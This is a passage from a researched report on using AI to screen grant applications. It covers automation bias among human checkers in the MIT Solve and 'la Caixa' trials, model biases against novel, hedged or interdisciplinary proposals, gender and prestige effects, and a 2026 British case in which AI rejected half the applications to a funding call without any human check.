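The second reason concerns how much doubt should be enough for a checker to rescue an application. If losing a good application is 50 times as bad as a needless rescue, for example, a checker should rescue anything with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being good. But the checkers feared that knowing about the flag would stop them from having doubts in the first place, and the second reason doesn't address that.

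It is reasonable for a flag to have some influence on a checker, because it is evidence. In the 2022 trial, one of the 116 flagged applications won a grant, compared with 32 of the other 430, so a checker should expect less of a flagged application. The influence becomes automation bias when she expects less than the evidence warrants, or stops looking for signs that the software is wrong. Encouraging checkers to overrule the software can help if the flag only makes them reluctant to disagree. If the flag makes them read less carefully, encouragement will lead them to rescue more applications without choosing them any better.

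### The MIT Solve experiment

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how an algorithm's verdict affects screeners. The researchers, from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health challenge. They recruited 228 people to screen them: 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates), 113 business undergraduates, and 43 members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income backgrounds.

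Each person screened applications under two of three conditions, in random order. The conditions were no AI recommendations, the AI's pass or fail verdict on each criterion, and those verdicts with the AI's written reasons. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, about 21 to 24 per application in each condition.

The AI, GPT-4, judged each application against MIT Solve's five criteria. Regular screeners regarded three of these as objective: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. A grant checker has to answer almost the same question as that last one.

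GPT-4 gave a percentage score for each of the five criteria, and an application passed only if every score was at least 75 per cent. Lane and colleagues chose this threshold to match MIT Solve's aim of screening out more than half of the applications. Of the 48 applications, 20 passed. The table shows how many of the screeners' decisions were passes, grouped by the AI's recommendation.

| AI's recommendation | Applications | Passed, AI hidden | Passed, verdict shown | Passed, verdict and reasons shown |
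|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 76% | 56% | 44% |
| All fails | 28 | 62% | 40% | 35% |

Screeners followed the AI's recommendations both to pass and to fail applications, but a recommendation to fail had about twice the effect. With AI help, they were 9 percentage points more likely overall to reject an application. They agreed with the AI 54 per cent of the time when they could not see its verdict, 73 per cent when they could, and 75 per cent when they also saw its reasons.

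Written reasons made no significant difference to the pass rate when the AI failed an application on objective criteria, but lowered it by a further 12 points when the AI failed one on subjective criteria. This is probably because screeners can check whether a prototype is missing, but can't check in the same way whether an application is weak. In the written reasons they may then find an argument for rejection that they might not have thought of themselves.

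The AI's verdict swayed experts too, though perhaps less than other screeners. On the subjective failures, the bare verdict lowered experts' pass rate by 12 points and other screeners' by 23, after allowing for differences between applications. When the verdict came with reasons, the drops were 27 and 34 points. Wagh and Hanna write in *The Future of Grant-Making*, MIT Solve's own account of the early findings, that seasoned reviewers used the AI more selectively. The smaller drops among experts are consistent with that, but the gaps between the groups could be due to chance.

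Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely screeners examined an application. Among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule an objective failure. But among those who saw only the verdict, those who clicked more were more likely to accept a subjective failure. Closer examination therefore did not always go with disagreement, and because screeners chose how much to click, the clicking may not have caused either pattern.

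### What the experiment implies for grant checkers

The results for failed applications come from only 28 cases, so a few unusual ones could have affected them. The AI was also designed to be stricter than people. It was told to pass nothing that did not clearly meet a criterion, while screeners told Lane and colleagues that they tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. A less strict AI would have disagreed with the screeners less often and had fewer chances to change their minds.

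The "la Caixa" checkers are more experienced than most of these screeners, they read scientific proposals, and two of them look at each application. They also see almost only flagged applications, whereas the MIT Solve screeners saw a mix of passes and failures. Checkers may give a flag less weight when nearly every application has one, but the flags also lower their expectations for the whole pile.

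A rough calculation still shows what hiding the flag might do. For applications the AI had failed, the odds of a pass (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were about 2.4 times as high when screeners couldn't see the verdict as when they could. In the 2025 round, each "la Caixa" checker doubted about 21 per cent of flags, assuming the two doubted equally often and independently. If hiding the flag raised the odds of doubt by the same factor, each would doubt about 40 per cent, and the pair would rescue 77 of the 122 flagged applications instead of 46. The screen would then save 135 full reviews instead of 228, before counting the time spent checking the unflagged applications mixed in.

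This supports the foundation's claim that hiding the flag would be expensive, though mainly because the extra rescues would require 93 more full reviews. Those rescues would also have some value. Even if the checkers picked the 31 additional applications at random from the 76 they had rejected, any good application among the 76 would have a 41 per cent chance of being rescued.

### Whether following the AI improved the decisions

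Agreeing more with an AI is not a problem if the AI is right, so Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges rate the 48 applications separately. A good screener should pass applications that the judges rate highly and fail those they rate poorly. Without AI help, the applications that screeners passed scored on average only 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they failed. The gap grew to 0.37 points when screeners saw only the AI's verdict and 0.31 when they also saw its reasons. For expected impact, the gaps were 0.21, 0.36 and 0.29 points, in the same order.

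So the verdict helped screeners tell better applications from worse ones, which is an argument against hiding it. But a funder that screens for merit cares most about the few outstanding applications, and a difference between averages can improve even while screeners reject more of those.

The team's later analyses found signs of that problem. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners with AI still did better than those without, but that adding reasons brought no improvement over the verdict alone and might lead people to reject more unconventional applications with high potential. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the 2026 version found that the verdict alone improved decisions but the verdict with reasons did not. Reasons also substantially increased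 the number of rejected applications that an expert panel would have advanced.

All three versions describe 228 people screening 48 applications, so they don't count as three separate findings. The result for giving reasons probably changed because the versions used different standards of quality. In the 2026 analysis, four experts decided which applications should have passed, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the software consultancy Okoone. Four people are a noisy standard, given how weakly reviewers agree. The versions agree on the more practical point that giving reasons makes people follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions any better than the verdict alone does.

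### Deference in other tasks

Scholars reviewing the literature on a question first screen hundreds of abstracts for relevance, a task much like a quick check of grant applications. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested whether an AI's appraisal influences that screening. In experiments with 977 people, the AI's appraisals consistently biased decisions in all three groups studied: Western graduate students, Asian graduates and Western professionals. The journal's prestige had little effect, except that people were more likely to include an irrelevant abstract if it came from a prestigious journal. Relevance is easier to define than merit, so these participants had a clearer basis for disagreeing with the AI than a grant checker has.

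People also defer when they could work out the right answer. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that, across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73 per cent of the time and overruled it 20 per cent. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the first experiment in that research, which used seven logic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A checker doesn't solve puzzles and has no chatbot to ask, so the 73 per cent is weak evidence of how often she would accept a wrong flag.

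*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent, while accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent. If advice reduces reviewers' doubt by anything like that much, the "la Caixa" rule of rescuing applications in cases of doubt will protect fewer applicants than it seems to.

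### When people overrule the machine

Reviewers don't follow the AI blindly. Even when they could see its reasons, MIT Solve screeners passed 35 per cent of the applications it had failed. That is about the same as the rescue rates in the live rounds at "la Caixa", though the MIT Solve figure is for one person and the "la Caixa" figures are for two. How often people overrule the AI matters less than whether they do so in the right cases.

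In a 2020 study of child protection, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that reviewers can recognise an algorithm's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of suspected maltreatment, and hotline workers decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had not seen the correct scores, but they had information that the software did not use, including what the caller had told them.

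A grant checker may have less information to work with. At "la Caixa", she can read the section on the team, which the models do not see. But she and the models have the same text on the science, so her advantage there depends on understanding it better in a few minutes.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. They reported in 2018 that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average, judged by how long the workers stayed. Unlike those managers, a person checking an algorithm's grant rejections is meant to overrule it when in doubt.

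People can also overrule an AI more often without becoming more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes later work by De-Arteaga, in which participants used an AI to guess people's occupations from short biographies. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when its explanation highlighted words related to gender than when it highlighted words related to the job. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. If a funder warned its checkers that the software was biased, they might overturn more rejections without saving any more good applications.

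Professionals don't reliably notice unfairness either. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, according to *Adaptive human oversight*, an account of the research by the company Roval AI.

### What changes a checker's behaviour

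Of the effects on reviewers, that of seeing the algorithm's verdict first is the best supported. Several MIT Solve screeners suggested in interviews that they should form an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the "la Caixa" checkers had wanted something similar. Stanford Impact Labs works in this order. At "la Caixa", asking checkers to record an opinion first would achieve little unless their pile also contained applications the algorithm had not flagged. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that alternatives to showing people the AI's advice and explanation at the outset significantly reduce overreliance, but that people like these alternatives less and some of them take longer.

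Written reasons are risky because they can persuade people without being correct. In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4 produced its reasons as plausible text, by the same process as its verdicts, rather than as a record of how it reached them. MIT Solve's staff often found that the organization's later tool gave wrong reasons, even when they agreed with its verdicts.

Sara Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, describes earlier research in which showing workers how an algorithm works made them more inclined to second-guess its recommendations. Whether people use an explanation at all seems to depend on how much effort it saves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's answer. The "la Caixa" engineers' chart has a similar weakness, because a checker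 still has to read a section to find out whether it deserved its low score.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a loan experiment in which participants often declined to see why an AI rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed racial or gender bias. They were most likely to decline when their bonuses depended on repayment. Offering checkers an explanation therefore does not guarantee that they will look at it, especially if the funder rewards them for getting through applications quickly.

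A funder that wants to explain the algorithm's verdict to reviewers could give reasons both for and against it. *Contrastive Explanations* cites research on fact-checking in which evidence for and against a claim reduced reliance on wrong AI predictions. Partial explanations may also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected short texts. These tasks have right answers, and nobody seems to have tried either approach on grant applications.

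Time per case probably matters, but the MIT Solve experiment can't show how much because everyone had the same timer. Screeners took about as long with the AI as without it. In the second half of a session, they spent about 25 seconds less on each application than in the first, and their pass rate was about 5 percentage points lower. They may have sped up through practice and become stricter through fatigue. Whatever the cause, a funder would be wise to give each checker the applications in a different order, so that the same applicants don't always come last.

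Having to justify an override should discourage reviewers from making one, an incentive that "la Caixa" acknowledged. The Allegheny workers corrected a machine's mistakes even though they needed approval to do so, but the study didn't compare them with workers who needed no approval. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of having to give reasons. A funder could instead let checkers rescue an application without explanation and ask them for a sentence on why each rejection is safe. This fits the foundation's view of which mistakes are worse, though it would slow down confirming a rejection, which is the most common decision.

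If only one flagged application in a hundred is good, a checker who accepts every flag without reading anything will be right 99 per cent of the time. She will also rarely come across a mistake that would remind her to look. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon finding that as AI becomes more reliable, it can become harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. Seeded control cases, which are strong applications that the funder adds to the pile, give checkers more to find and let the funder measure how much they catch. The 13 unflagged applications in the 2022 trial served this purpose on a small scale, and showed that two checkers had turned down a future winner that none of the models had marked down.

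## Which good applications are rejected, and whose they are

A funder can test its checkers by adding strong applications to the flagged pile. It has to decide which kinds to add, because some wrong flags are probably much easier to catch than others. Checkers can often see that software has misapplied a rule, but they may share its bias toward projects that resemble past winners. No published trial seems to have sorted its wrongful rejections by cause, or by the applicants' gender, language or institution. Most of the evidence comes from separate studies of models and of reviewers.

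| Why the algorithm flags a good application | Would a brief check catch it? | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual topic or method | Often not, if checkers share the preference | Two winners missed at "la Caixa"; no catch rate |
| Unfamiliar or hesitant wording | Probably, if the checker knows the field | Effects on models and full reviewers, not on checkers |
| Impact that looks local or narrow | Often not | One of the two missed winners; reviewers' comments on papers |
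| Work between disciplines | Perhaps, if the checkers come from different fields | Almost nothing |
| Misread eligibility or scope rule | Usually, if the checker can see the rule | The software's errors, not the checkers' |
| Bias learned from past reviewers | Rarely, because it shows only in totals | Past scores at "la Caixa", not flags |

### Why a model marks down the unfamiliar

A classifier trained on a funder's past applications uses the scores of similar ones to estimate how likely a new application is to score badly. It doesn't assess whether the idea is good. Suppose 60 earlier applications used a rare method and 45 of them scored badly. A model that can detect the method, but not how well an applicant uses it, will give the next such application about a 75 per cent chance of scoring badly. That estimate is right on average for the group, but too high for every good application in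 it.

The 45 applications may have failed because the method was poor, because the applicants were new to it or because reviewers distrusted it. The model has only the texts and the scores, which don't show which explanation is right. A completely new idea has no earlier cases, so the model has to rely on whatever the text shares with ordinary applications, such as vocabulary and structure. An original project will often lack the features that high-scoring applications have in common.

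A general language model hasn't learned from one funder's decisions, so it need not have the same preference. The evidence on these models is thin. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Diogo Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. People were more likely to select the proposals that human raters considered more novel, but GPT-4o was not. This suggests that GPT-4o did not reward novelty, which is a milder fault than penalising it.

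Other systems may behave differently. *PRISM* (2026) tested AI systems that review papers. One system described the work as novel in 83 per cent of its comments about novelty, another in 41 per cent, and human reviewers in 62 per cent. A gap that wide suggests a funder should test the particular system it plans to use, though calling a paper novel is not the same as scoring it highly.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human experts might be more open than a language model to an emerging challenge, such as a new virus. If a topic became urgent after a model's training ended, the model's assessment can't reflect that unless the information is in its input. A checker who follows the news in her field would know, so this is one kind of novelty that a brief check could well catch.

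### Whether people penalise novelty too

Liu and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and others, which randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Random assignment makes this good evidence about how people score, because it rules out that novel proposals simply went to harsher evaluators.

In the Austrian study, by contrast, people favoured the proposals that raters had called novel. The two studies may have measured different things. Raters may be more likely to call a proposal novel if they like it, so proposals rated as novel could be selected more often even if novelty itself doesn't improve their chances.

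The American study that linked AI writing to less original proposals offers a less direct clue. It covered 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 awards from the National Science Foundation and NIH, according to Times Higher Education. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) reports that NIH was more likely to fund proposals with more signs of AI writing. As far as the researchers know, both agencies rely on human reviewers. The researchers say they can only speculate about the reason. Reviewers may prefer familiar ideas, or AI may have made the proposals clearer.

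These evaluators all had time for a proper evaluation. A checker has only a few minutes, which may be enough to recognise a good project of a familiar kind but not to work out whether an unfamiliar one makes sense. If full reviewers are somewhat wary of novelty, checkers are likely to be warier. The two winners that the checkers rejected at "la Caixa" were both unlike the programme's usual successes, which fits this expectation, but two cases are too few to establish it.

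### What happens when the errors coincide

How much a check adds depends on whether the checkers make mistakes on the same applications as the algorithm. In an invented example, 80 conventional and 20 unconventional applications would win funding in full peer review. The algorithm flags four of the conventional applications and six of the unconventional ones. If the checkers read all 100, they would wrongly reject 30.

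If the checkers are equally likely to miss either kind of winner, they miss 30 per cent of the ten flagged winners. If they instead miss 20 per cent of conventional winners and 70 per cent of unconventional ones, they still miss 30 of the 100 (16 conventional and 14 unconventional), so they are no worse overall.

| | Conventional | Unconventional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would win funding | 80 | 20 | 100 |
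| Flagged by the algorithm | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Lost if checkers miss both kinds equally | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Lost if checkers share the algorithm's preference | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5 |

The shared preference lowers recall only from 97 to 95 per cent, which a funder might not notice. But an unconventional winner's risk of rejection rises from 9 to 21 per cent, while a conventional winner's falls from 1.5 to 1 per cent. In the worst case, the 30 winners that the checkers would miss include all ten that the algorithm flags, so the check saves none of them.

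Adding another checker with the same background would help less than is usually calculated, because both would tend to accept the same wrong flags. A funder could do better by choosing one checker from outside its past selection committees, or by asking one to look only for ideas that the programme has never funded. Nobody seems to have tested either approach.

### Hesitant and non-native wording

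*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording alone changes the scores that language models give. An AI model rewrote 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each in several styles, without changing the science. Six other models then reviewed the versions separately.

Versions written in the style of non-native English speakers scored almost the same as native-style versions, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the six models. Confidence mattered much more, and all six models gave higher average scores to versions that stated their claims firmly than to versions full of phrases like "appears to" and "may". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 per cent of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6 per cent. For 21 per cent of papers, only the confident version scored high enough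 for acceptance.

The hesitant versions had about nine times as many hedging expressions as the original papers, so ordinary caution would probably hurt an applicant less. The non-native versions used a narrower range of words and sentence patterns but contained no grammatical mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat ungrammatical English.

Human reviewers may be worse on this point. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated the same research lower when the abstract sounded non-native, though the experimenters regarded the evidence as preliminary. They also cite a study of submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*, in which papers from countries where English is not the main language received lower scores and were accepted less often, even after the researchers allowed for other differences.

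A classifier trained on past applications relies heavily on familiar wording. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that the "la Caixa" software may flag a proposal because its language differs from that of past successes, even though it deserves full review.

A specialist who knows to look for the problem can often recognize a sound experiment described in awkward sentences. But someone reading quickly also relies on fluent writing to follow the argument. No study has measured how often checkers overturn rejections of such applications. The problem may be shrinking, since applicants can now use AI to fix their English and remove their hedges.

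### Work that looks narrow or falls between fields

Some of the full reviewers thought that one of the winners the "la Caixa" checkers had turned down was too local in its impact. There is evidence from research on language technology that reviewers make this objection too readily. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, used an AI model to search 15,645 peer reviews for comments that judged a paper by the language it studied rather than its quality.

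The model found such comments in 14.79 per cent of reviews of papers about a single language other than English, compared with 0.37 per cent for papers about English. Unfair criticism was more common than unfair praise. Reviewers most often wanted proof that a result held in other languages, when the authors had never claimed it did. One reviewer wanted a study of Korean to include Japanese.

These figures count comments, so they don't show how many papers were rejected. Still, they suggest that specialists often treat the most-studied case as general and everything else as narrow. A checker who does the same will agree with a flag on a project about one region's disease. Funders could instruct checkers to ask whether the impact is too small for the call, not whether it is local.

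The evidence on work between disciplines is weaker. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a review of earlier research, that reviewers' biases can be stronger when a paper or proposal is interdisciplinary or less traditional. For example, a model that has learned what good applications look like in each field may rate a project combining engineering and psychiatry as weak. A checker from either field can properly judge only the part in their own field.

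Using two checkers from different fields should help if either can rescue an application alone, because each can act on the strengths she recognises. Reviewers from different fields also need not disagree. In the Swedish fellowship competition that Sandström and Thelwall studied, an application that seemed interdisciplinary could go to two panels, and panels that scored the same application agreed fairly well. But those panels made full assessments, and no one seems to have counted how many interdisciplinary applications a screen flags or its checkers rescue.

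### Misread rules

When software wrongly excludes a proposal because it contains a forbidden phrase, the error should be among the easiest to catch. A checker can read the sentence and see whether the exclusion makes sense, even if she isn't an expert on the research. She may also find that the same phrase has excluded several other proposals, and correcting that one rule could reinstate them all.

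But the checker has to know which rule the software applied. Nagarajappa and colleagues see an advantage in keyword lists here, since staff can trace each decision to particular words and improve the lists over time. A language model's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to how it decided. The Indian test by Nagarajappa and colleagues involved no checkers, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong flags a person would have caught.

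### The bias check at "la Caixa"

The foundation checked its evaluations since the programme began in 2017 for gender and geographic bias and found no systematic bias. This is reassuring about the scores used to train the models, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to know how large a bias the analysis could have missed.

It also tested the reviewers, not the models. A model can treat groups differently even if its training scores were fair, because it replaces a reviewer's judgement with cruder signals. For example, if women propose interview studies more often than men do, and interview studies have tended to score badly, the model may mark down the good ones along with the bad. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether women lead a larger share of the flagged proposals than of all proposals, but don't report doing so.

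The checkers raised a similar worry after the trial. They asked how anyone could be sure that, even without personal data, the algorithm didn't discriminate by gender or mother tongue if these had influenced earlier reviewers. They also pointed out that a limited group of people reviewed applications every year. The foundation agreed that unconscious biases in past reviews would carry over into the model. Its remedies are to monitor the results and widen or rotate the pool of reviewers.

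The checkers are unlikely to catch such a bias, because each flag can look reasonable on its own. If the algorithm flags 24 per cent of applications led by women and 18 per cent of those led by men, a checker cannot see the difference by reading any single application.

### Why removing names may not be enough

In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 89,744 British journal articles without the authors' names. They compared its ranking with one based on experts' scores from a national assessment. Relative to the expert scores, ChatGPT ranked articles with a male first author higher in 23 of 34 subject areas. The difference was statistically significant in 13 areas and favoured men in 11 of those.

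The differences were generally small. The comparison was rough because experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so each article was assigned the average score of the department that submitted it. Writing style, as measured by the complexity of the abstracts, didn't explain the pattern.

Topics and methods may explain it instead. Earlier studies found that ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to theory, statistics and experiments, and lower ones to surveys. In some fields women are more likely than men to use interviews or other qualitative methods, and gender differences in topic can be even larger. Among British authors, women outnumber men by 19 to 1 in maternity and midwifery, while men outnumber women by 12.5 to 1 in geometry and topology. A model that scores some subjects slightly higher will therefore score one gender slightly higher, whether or not applicants' names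 are included.

A model may also be able to identify the author. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from ten recent papers, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them, without internet access. Earlier drafts and press coverage were evidently in its training data. Grant applications are usually confidential, so they would be harder for a model to recognise, but many continue work that the applicant has already published.

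### Gender and connections in Swedish peer review

The best-known evidence of bias in grant review is Wennerås and Wold's 1997 study of Swedish medical fellowships, which compared reviewers' competence scores with applicants' publication records. A woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to receive the same score. Applicants with ties to a committee member also scored higher than equally productive applicants without them, although members were not supposed to score people they had ties to.

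The study covered a single round with just over 100 applicants. In 2008, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten published a similar analysis of newer Swedish medical applications. This time women received scores about 10 per cent higher than comparable men, but a connection to a reviewer still added about 15 per cent to an applicant's score. Sandström and Thelwall add that later reanalyses of the original data highlighted how many criteria the panels weighed and how they shaped individual reviewers' judgements.

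The evidence that connections help applicants is therefore stronger than the evidence that women are at a disadvantage, which may have been specific to that period. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions.

A model trained on the 1994 scores, without names, could have learned to favour the topics and vocabulary of the committee members' laboratories. Their former students would probably share these, so the model could have favoured those students without being able to identify them.

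### Whether an algorithm could be fairer

If reviewers favour people they know or institutions they admire, software that reads only the science might treat unknown applicants better. There is good evidence that knowing who the applicant is affects reviewers' judgement. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal, where hiding authors' identities reduced acceptances for those at top institutions. In Canada, Holly Witteman and colleagues reported in 2019 that men's success rate for health research grants was about 4 percentage points higher than women's when reviewers focused on the applicant, but only about 1 point higher when they focused on the science.

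But these studies show the benefit of judging work without considering who did it, which people can do too. A language model that sees the applicant's identity has its own biases. Howell and colleagues attached 40 invented names and four real universities to the ten papers and collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini. In every field, papers scored lower when they appeared to come from one of the two less prestigious universities. Women at those universities faced an additional penalty. Prestige had smaller effects on recommendations to reject, and most of these were too fragile to rely on.

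The effect of gender alone varies by model. Kousha and Thelwall describe a test of nine models on 252 machine learning papers, in which Gemini and Llama tended to favour male names, and ChatGPT-4o mini and Mistral female ones. The effects were small, and all these models are now old. Newer ones might differ in either direction.

At "la Caixa", the algorithm ignores applicants' identity, but the human checkers can read the section on the team. They may therefore give a well-known applicant whose proposal was flagged the benefit of the doubt more often than an unknown one with an equally good idea. A funder could prevent this by hiding the team section from the checkers too, but they would then lose one of their few advantages over the algorithm.

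To show that an algorithm is fairer than reviewers, a funder would have to compare its flags with their decisions on the same applications, group by group. No funder seems to have published such a comparison. Kousha and Thelwall's study comes closest, and its model was slightly less favourable to women than the expert scores were. Software is easier to test in one respect, because a funder can change the name on an application and run it again, while a reviewer would remember the first version.

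### Questions that are not ready to compete

Some worthwhile research would go unfunded even if the algorithm, the checkers and the full reviewers all applied the criteria perfectly. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. She has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. A rival who already has data and early results proposes a similar study of an English-language system. A panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible. But if readiness keeps deciding the competition, they argue, the lack of past research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

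They expect the problem to grow because, as AI makes good writing easy, panels may give more weight to preliminary data and established partnerships. Both are useful signs that a project will succeed, but they also depend on earlier funding. A screen trained on past scores would learn the same signs and apply them before anyone had considered why an applicant lacked them.

A shadow trial would not reveal this loss, because full peer review would also turn the first researcher down. Her rejection therefore wouldn't count as wrongful, whether the standard was being shortlisted or being funded. Better checkers wouldn't help either, unless the funder told them to rescue applications that addressed important questions but weren't yet ready, and full peer review would then reject most of those.

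Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would resolve. The first researcher could use one to build her dataset without competing against people who already have their data. This answers the objection that funders are right to prefer feasible projects.

A Dutch study compared early-career applicants whose review scores were almost identical but fell on either side of the funding line. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The effect on flagged applicants could be different, since they usually rank far below the funding line. But if a wrongful rejection discourages them in the same way, the funder also loses their later applications, which a count of errors in a single round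 would not include.

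## A British call in which AI rejected half the applications without a human check

In 2026, a British research network used AI to reject half the applications to a funding call before anyone had read them. Academics complained, and the network promised to review every application again. It had published no result by early December, so nobody outside the network knew how many good applications the AI had rejected. The case also raises the legal question of how much a person has to do before a rejection counts as a human decision.

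### The call

The network is CRANE, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment. Oxford University's computer science department leads it with £6 million from EPSRC, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In its annual report, CRANE (2026) counted 639 recipients on its mailing list. The network passes part of its grant to members through its own competitions, which makes it a small research funder.

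CRANE's main call opened on 15 June and offered up to about £580,000 for pilot projects, in awards of up to £50,000 (CRANE, 2026). That was enough for 11 awards of the maximum size. Proposals could be up to 4,000 words and were due by 31 July. CRANE planned to announce the results by 11 September, which left six weeks for the reviews and a panel meeting. It wanted researchers to study, among other topics, how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

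### What CRANE told applicants about AI

In the call document, CRANE said that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides for an online talk that month, CRANE (2026) said only that it might use AI in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations". The call's web page, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, linked to the full document but did not mention AI in assessment.

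CRANE could therefore argue that it had given notice. But its assurances about reviewers' accountability and the panel's ranking protect only the applications that get past the AI. An application that AI rejects at the start has no reviewer and never reaches the panel.

CRANE also told applicants that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, and that the panel would identify any that were not fundable. Rejecting half of the applications unread seems inconsistent with that.

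On its pages about the call, CRANE doesn't name the tool or say which criteria the tool applied, which makes it harder to judge how risky the cut was. The call's first criterion was whether cyber security was central to the project, and a person could quickly spot most mistakes about that. Other criteria, such as novelty and whether the plan was realistic, require a judgement of merit, and mistakes in those judgements are much harder to see.

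### The complaints and the second review

Times Higher Education reported the rejections and academics' dismay at them on 25 September. On 5 October, its *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to redoing the review. UKRI faced criticism too, although CRANE had run the call.

CRANE said it would reassess all the applications, including those the AI had not rejected. This is fairer than reading only the rejected half, because the money is limited and a reinstated application has to compete with the others on equal terms. It also further delays applicants whose projects were due to start between October and December.

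On 3 December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and showed no awards or outcome from the second review. No later report seems to have appeared. The key figure is the number of AI-rejected applications that the second review selects. The 2022 trial at "la Caixa" is the only other known case in which people fully reviewed applications that an algorithm had rejected on merit or fit. CRANE intends to keep a record of its decisions until 2030, so it could publish the figure even after making the awards. The figure would be most useful if the new reviewers didn't know which applications the AI had rejected.

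### What a cut of half could cost

Thelwall and colleagues suggest using a language model to pick out the weakest proposals or to replace one human reviewer. Rejecting half the applications goes well beyond either use. Their best model's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 35 per cent of the proposals that reviewers ranked in the top fifth would fall in the model's bottom half. Even with a correlation of 0.6, typical of the tests on neutron-beam proposals in Tennessee, the figure would be about 16 per cent.

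Suppose CRANE could fund 11 projects, the top fifth of its applications. Rejecting half the applications would then have removed about four of the 11 at the lower correlation and two at the higher one. CRANE's tool could have been better or worse than either model, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the risk.

Checking the rejections would not have taken long. If 100 people had applied, the AI would have rejected 50. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 4,000-word proposal takes about 17 minutes to read. Having two people read each of the 50 in full would have taken about 28 hours in total, and a network with hundreds of contacts could have shared that work over six weeks.

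### Data protection law

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

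This rule fits grant screening awkwardly because the right belongs to individuals, while the formal applicant is often a university. But a proposal is probably its author's personal data, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that written exam answers were the candidate's personal data. Removing the author's name before the software reads the text makes little difference if the funder then links the result back to the author.

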